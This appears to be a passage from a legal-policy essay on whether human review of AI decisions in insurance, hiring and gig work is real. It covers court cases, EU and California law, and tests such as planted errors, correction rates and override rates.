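### How the evidence came out

| Case | Evidence of weak review | Where it came from | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Alleged volume of denials and 1.2-second average | Internal documents and former staff, through journalists | Two claims can proceed, with no findings on the facts |
| UnitedHealth | Stay-length target, reversals on appeal | Internal documents, followed by court-ordered disclosure | Two contract claims can proceed, with no findings on the facts |
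| Workday | A rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after the application | Mobley's own emails | Agency theory can proceed, with no findings on the facts |
| Proctor Hospital | Manager did not follow up Staub's complaint of bias | Staub's grievance and the trial | A separate investigation does not automatically protect the employer |
| Uber | No proof of reviewers' expertise, no conversation with drivers | Drivers' own experience and gaps in Uber's explanation | Human involvement was largely symbolic |

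Mobley's evidence was the easiest to obtain. His rejection email came at 1:50 in the morning, when few recruiters read applications, which made an automated rejection plausible. Most patients have no similar evidence. An insurer's letter may be dated days after the decision, and it does not show how long anyone spent on the file.

In the United States, patients usually need some evidence before a court will make the insurer produce more, so they may depend on leaks. Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs in the Cigna case, received a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed a claim. He alleges that he learned what this meant only from the 2023 article. His unfair competition claim was too late by then, but his fiduciary claim survived because the letter did not prove that he actually knew of the alleged breach.

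Once a suit survives the first stage, courts can order a company to disclose much more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose records going back to 2017, before it began using nH Predict, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after. UnitedHealth must produce documents on the system's goals, including whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth to handle these claims. It must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, and documents from the internal board that reviewed its AI.

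The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over nH Predict's source code or data. The source code might help explain why a prediction was wrong, but staff targets and disciplinary records are more likely to show whether anyone was free to correct it. UnitedHealth also wanted to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to whether nH Predict replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, which matters because a mistake that looks isolated in one patient's file may turn out to be routine when thousands of files are compared.

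The Dutch appeal court helped the drivers by expecting Uber, which knew what its Kraków team had done, to explain it. When Uber's explanation fell short, the court ruled against it on that point. By contrast, three American patients in the Cigna case lost two of their claims because they could not contradict a sworn statement about records that Cigna held. If American courts also made firms prove that their reviewers had examined a decision, firms would gain less by keeping no record of what the reviewers did.

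Firms can also keep some of their most useful evidence confidential. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley* refused to order Workday to produce its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. An insurer might similarly ask its lawyers to test how many planted errors its reviewers catch. It could then try to withhold bad results, but it would risk losing the privilege if it used good ones in its defence.

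## How could the law test whether oversight works?

A law on human oversight could test whether the operator is able to spot an error and stop it, whether the employer followed procedures such as assigning a reviewer and keeping logs, or how many errors reviewers catch. Recent European and American laws on AI concentrate on the operator's ability and the employer's procedures. They do not require planted-error tests, which is partly why an insurer can keep the results of such a test private.

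### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring staff, scoring credit and pricing health insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not explicitly include a private insurer's decisions on claims, so the system in the stroke patient's case might fall outside these duties.

Article 14 requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. According to Bauer, draft guidelines from the European Commission apply the same idea to classification, so a firm cannot take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn the output.

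Article 26 requires the deployer, which is usually the employer, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to read a file, but the requirement doesn't mention time. The article's third paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A developer's instructions could therefore require a clinician to examine every file but leave the insurer to decide how many clinicians to hire.

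Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division of duties. Only the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes. The software firm could put a warning about the bias on the reviewer's screen while the insurer kept its six-second quota. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because often nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

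The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in security video. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A regulator can easily verify that they did, but two people who compare the same poor photographs may well make the same mistake.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer therefore has a reason to buy a system before the deadline and leave its design unchanged, even if a redesign would help reviewers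 catch more errors.

The Omnibus also softened a training duty that has applied since February 2025. Firms originally had to take steps to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Union's new wording, they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An insurer could probably comply by offering a course, regardless of how much its reviewers learned.

### The EU's product liability reform

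The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a firm's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

The new Product Liability Directive is still going ahead, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, so a developer is strictly liable if a defect in its AI system injures someone. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one until the developer disproves it.

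The directive does little to make employers check whether oversight works. An insurer that merely uses the system is not its manufacturer, though it could become one by substantially modifying the system. The reviewer's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The stroke patient could be compensated for the broken hip without anyone examining the six-second quota. A patient who stayed in hospital and paid the bill could not claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

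### California's AB 316 and SB 947

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law in October 2025, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

The law firm Baker Botts thinks the law rules out an argument that probably would not have worked anyway. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. The stroke patient's insurer could argue that no reasonable reviewer would have caught the error, or that the developer was more at fault. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. The statute also sets no standard for human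 oversight.

SB 947 does set one, for employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), and it applies from 1 July 2027.

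The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. This gives the reviewer authority that the staff in the UnitedHealth case allegedly lacked.

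But the final law allows a weaker check than an earlier version did. The version described in the California Legislature's committee analysis, *SB 947*, required an "independent investigation" whenever an automated system helped with the decision. The final text lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that the system used. If software marks a warehouse worker as slow because a faulty scanner missed a third of the parcels, a manager who compares the score with the scanner's records will find the same low count. The manager might discover the fault by talking to the worker, but the law does not require it.

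Legislators narrowed the bill in other ways. The June version in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) also covered "deactivation", such as when an app closes a driver's account. The final ban on relying solely on automation mentions only discipline and termination. The law firm Crowell described a version that let workers sue, but the final enforcement section names only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

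The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The basic penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $120, and the state catches 5% of violations. Skipping the review then saves $120 and adds an expected penalty of $25. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which might matter more to a large employer.

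The burden of proof may be the law's most useful feature, because workers do not have to find out what happened inside the firm. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

### Credit for following a framework

Some states reward firms for following a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a firm a defence against the state's attorney general if it discovered its own violation through certain means, such as testing or an internal review. For an internal review to count, the firm must substantially follow NIST's framework or a similar one. Colorado's AI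 Act, passed in 2024 and later postponed, originally offered a similar defence to firms that also fixed the problem.

Neither law gives an employer a defence against an ordinary negligence claim. A 2018 Ohio law on data breaches offers a possible model. Under it, a business whose cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework has a defence to tort claims that poor security caused a breach.

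NIST's AI framework recommends that firms define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but it sets no minimum level of performance. An insurer could find that its reviewers catch 3 out of 100 errors, document the result, and still be following the framework.

| Rule | Start date | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Capability: whether people can understand, override and stop the system |
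| AI Act, Article 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Capability and procedure: whether the employer assigned competent people with authority and support |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Whether the AI system was defective, whatever the checking was like |
| California AB 316 | January 2026 | Nothing about oversight |
| California SB 947 | July 2027 | Procedure: whether a human corroborated the output |
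| Texas AI act's defence | January 2026 | Procedure: how the firm discovered its violation |

None of these rules requires an employer to show how many errors its reviewers catch. The European Union has instructed the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and the Commission could use them to recommend tests that measure this.

### Planting known errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners with false threats for decades. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. An insurer could test its reviewers in a similar way, using old claims that it now knows it wrongly denied. It would change the names and dates, add the claims to the reviewers' queue with the system's original recommendation, and make sure no decision on them reached a patient.

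Planting errors in reviewers' work is the most direct way to measure whether they catch errors under their normal workload. It also makes errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The planted errors must come without warning, because a test on an announced day measures only how well reviewers check when they know someone is watching.

An employer could inflate its score by planting obvious errors, such as a claim that lists a 40-year-old as a newborn. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted files, or overrule every doubtful recommendation to be safe. An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing files from denials that patients had overturned on appeal, and adding correct denials to see how many the reviewers wrongly overrule.

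A long-running programme of planted errors may still miss serious weaknesses. Results leaked in 2015 showed that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, while the projected images test only how well screeners read X-rays.

The right test depends on the operator's job. Gaube and colleagues call it "handover" when a person takes control because the AI system has failed or reached its limits. An employer could test an operator like Vasquez on a closed track by making the system fail and timing the response. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish checking single outputs from "systemic oversight", in which someone studies results over many decisions and can change the system or the way people work. Planted errors are useful only if someone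 is responsible for systemic oversight, because otherwise nobody will act on a score of 3 out of 100.

### Correction rates

A correction rate is the share of the AI system's real errors that reviewers correct. This measure is more realistic than a test with planted errors, but to calculate it, the employer has to find out how many errors the reviewers missed.

The usual way to estimate the correction rate, the share of wrong denials that reviewers overrule, is to recheck a random sample. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 recommended denials. They rightly overrule 60, wrongly overrule 10 and uphold 930. A careful recheck of 100 upheld denials finds that 4 were wrong, which suggests that about 37 of the 930 were wrong. The correction rate is then 60 ÷ (60 + 37), or about 62%. But because the sample contained only 4 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The insurer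 would need to recheck several hundred files to be reasonably confident.

The employer can raise the measured share of errors its reviewers catch, without catching more, by defining an error narrowly. If it counts only denials reversed on appeal, and hardly any patients appeal, its reviewers will seem to miss almost nothing. It can also raise the figure by showing the person who rechecks a case what the system and the first reviewer decided, since people tend to agree with a decision they have already seen. It would be better to have two clinicians recheck each case without seeing the earlier decisions, though they may disagree when the right answer is a matter of judgment.

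### Time and caseload

Time per decision is more useful for detecting poor checking than for confirming good checking. Six seconds is plainly too short, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be doing something else, especially if they know that the employer measures time.

Averages can also hide very short reviews. If reviewers spend six seconds on each of 60 files and 12 minutes on each of another 40, the average is almost five minutes. A court should therefore ask for the full distribution of review times, and for the time spent on the type of file that led to the injury.

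Caseload is harder to fake because employers usually record the numbers of claims and staff for other reasons. A reviewer who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each on average, even if the review software recorded more. An employer could still inflate its number of reviewers by counting managers who rarely open a file. Also, a low caseload shows only that reviewers had time to check the files.

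### When a 2% override rate means nothing

The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect and seems to show whether reviewers use their power to overrule the system. A rate of zero over thousands of files is suspicious unless the system is nearly perfect, but a rate above zero is hard to interpret.

Reviewers at two insurers could each overrule 20 of 1,000 denials recommended by AI, even if one insurer has a good AI system and careful reviewers, while the other has a poor system and reviewers who overrule a few denials at random to appear to be exercising judgment.

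| | Careful reviewers | Random overruling |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 100 |
| Denials overruled | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 18 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 2 | 18 |
| Share of errors caught | 72% | 2% |
| Patients still wrongly denied care | 7 | 98 |

Knowing how accurate the system is would not solve the problem. If the random reviewers used the better system, they would still overrule 2% of its recommendations but catch an average of only one error in every 2,000 files.

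The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong (e), the share of its errors that reviewers catch (c), and the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule (f). It equals e × c + (1 − e) × f. At the first insurer, this is 2.5% × 72% + 97.5% × 0.205%, or 2%. Many other combinations of e, c and f give the same rate.

A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If a regulator required 5%, the first insurer's reviewers would have to overrule 50 denials. Only 25 of the insurer's denials are wrong, so the reviewers would have to overturn at least 25 correct ones.

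The override rate is useful when combined with other measures. If a recheck shows that 18 of the first insurer's 20 overrulings were right, and its reviewers catch 72% of planted errors, the system probably made about 18 ÷ 0.72 = 25 errors, of which an estimated 7 got through. But if the planted errors were too easy to spot and reviewers caught 90% of them, the same calculation would give 20 errors, with only 2 getting through, and the insurer would overlook five of the seven patients affected.

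### Strict liability for the employer

Lawmakers could make an employer pay whenever an AI system's error gets past the employer's reviewers and injures someone, even if no reviewer was careless. The employer could then no longer use the six-second quota as a defence. Economic models suggest that the employer would also have a reason to improve the parts of its checking that courts can't observe. However, it might avoid keeping logs that help victims sue.

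The best objection is that such a rule could discourage employers from using AI that makes their decisions safer. Suppose an insurer's staff wrongly deny 50 patients in every 1,000 without AI, and are negligent in 20 of those cases. With AI and good checking, they wrongly deny 30 and are negligent in 10. Under the present rules, the AI reduces the insurer's liability from 20 cases to 10. If the insurer becomes strictly liable only when it uses AI, it pays for 30 cases with the AI and 20 without it. It would then save money by giving up the AI, even though its staff would wrongly deny 20 more patients in every 1,000.

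Lawmakers could address this by applying strict liability to every wrongful denial, whether or not software was involved. The insurer would then pay for 50 cases without AI and 30 with it. This would change tort law much more, and courts would still have to decide which denials were wrong, but it seems better than a rule that treats the same injury differently because of the technology behind it.

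### Making the employer prove its checking

Reversing the burden of proof would keep negligence as the standard but require the employer to show that it had checked properly, so employers would gain less by keeping no records. SB 947 already does this for some employment decisions, and Germany's section 831 has long done something similar for employers in general.

This could reward the firm with the best records rather than the one whose reviewers catch the most errors. The insurer whose certified reviewers caught 3 errors in 100 could give a court plenty of documents, while the disorganised insurer whose nurses caught 70 would have almost none.

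Lawmakers could require the employer to prove that the reviewer had the relevant information, enough time and the power to overrule the AI, and that reviewers in the same conditions catch most errors like the one in dispute. The first insurer's certificates would not help it meet the last requirement. The second insurer could ask an outside body to test its nurses, even after the patient had sued. The test would measure their current work rather than their work on the day of the denial, but it would be better evidence than a certificate.

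### A defence based on test results

A compliance defence could also depend on results. An employer might owe lower damages if, for example, its reviewers caught at least 70% of planted errors and overruled no more than 5% of correct recommendations. An employer that fell short would have to improve its checking, or cheat on the test, to qualify.

Luck is a serious problem with any pass mark. If an insurer's reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, they will catch at least 14 out of 20 planted errors a quarter of the time. An insurer that runs the test four times and reports only its best score has a 68% chance of passing. It could try to keep the other three results confidential, as Workday did with its bias tests.

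Lawmakers could require a larger test and make the employer register each test with an outside body before it starts. With 200 planted errors and the same 70% pass mark, those reviewers would pass less than 1% of the time. At $15 for ten minutes of a reviewer's time, reviewing the 200 files would cost $3,000, which a large insurer could easily afford. A small clinic might need to share a test with others.

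The defence would still hurt some victims if it reduced their compensation, because an injured patient gains nothing from the reviewers' good score on other files. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a good score reduce only fines and punitive damages. The employer would then have less reason to take the test, but the patient would still get the full $200,000 for a broken hip.

### Insurance priced on tests

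Many employers buy insurance against liability, so an insurer could base their premiums on how well their staff catch planted errors. Hartford Steam Boiler has done similar work since 1866, both insuring and inspecting boilers. An insurer that covers many firms could also compare their results and notice when a test was too easy.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check AI output. Bauer argues that a firm's insurance cover is no indication of its quality if the insurer doesn't monitor the firm. If the premium depends only on the firm's written policy and training certificates, a firm that makes only token checks pays the same as one that checks properly. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk, and generative AI exclusions began to appear in January 2026.

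Suppose the liability insurer does test its customers and sets each premium equal to the compensation it expects to pay. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 errors a year, real checking costs $270,000 more than token checking and prevents $1.4 million of harm. If every victim wins compensation, real checking cuts the premium by $1.4 million, and the firm gains $1.13 million. If only 20% of victims win, it cuts the premium by $280,000, and the firm gains just $10,000. A test that costs more than that removes the gain.

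The main objection to relying on insurance is that premiums reflect expected payments to victims, which may be far smaller than the harm. The best reply is to combine insurance with a rule that helps more victims prove their claims. If reversing the burden of proof raised the share of victims who win from 20% to 50%, real checking would cut the firm's premium by $700,000, well over twice what the checking costs.
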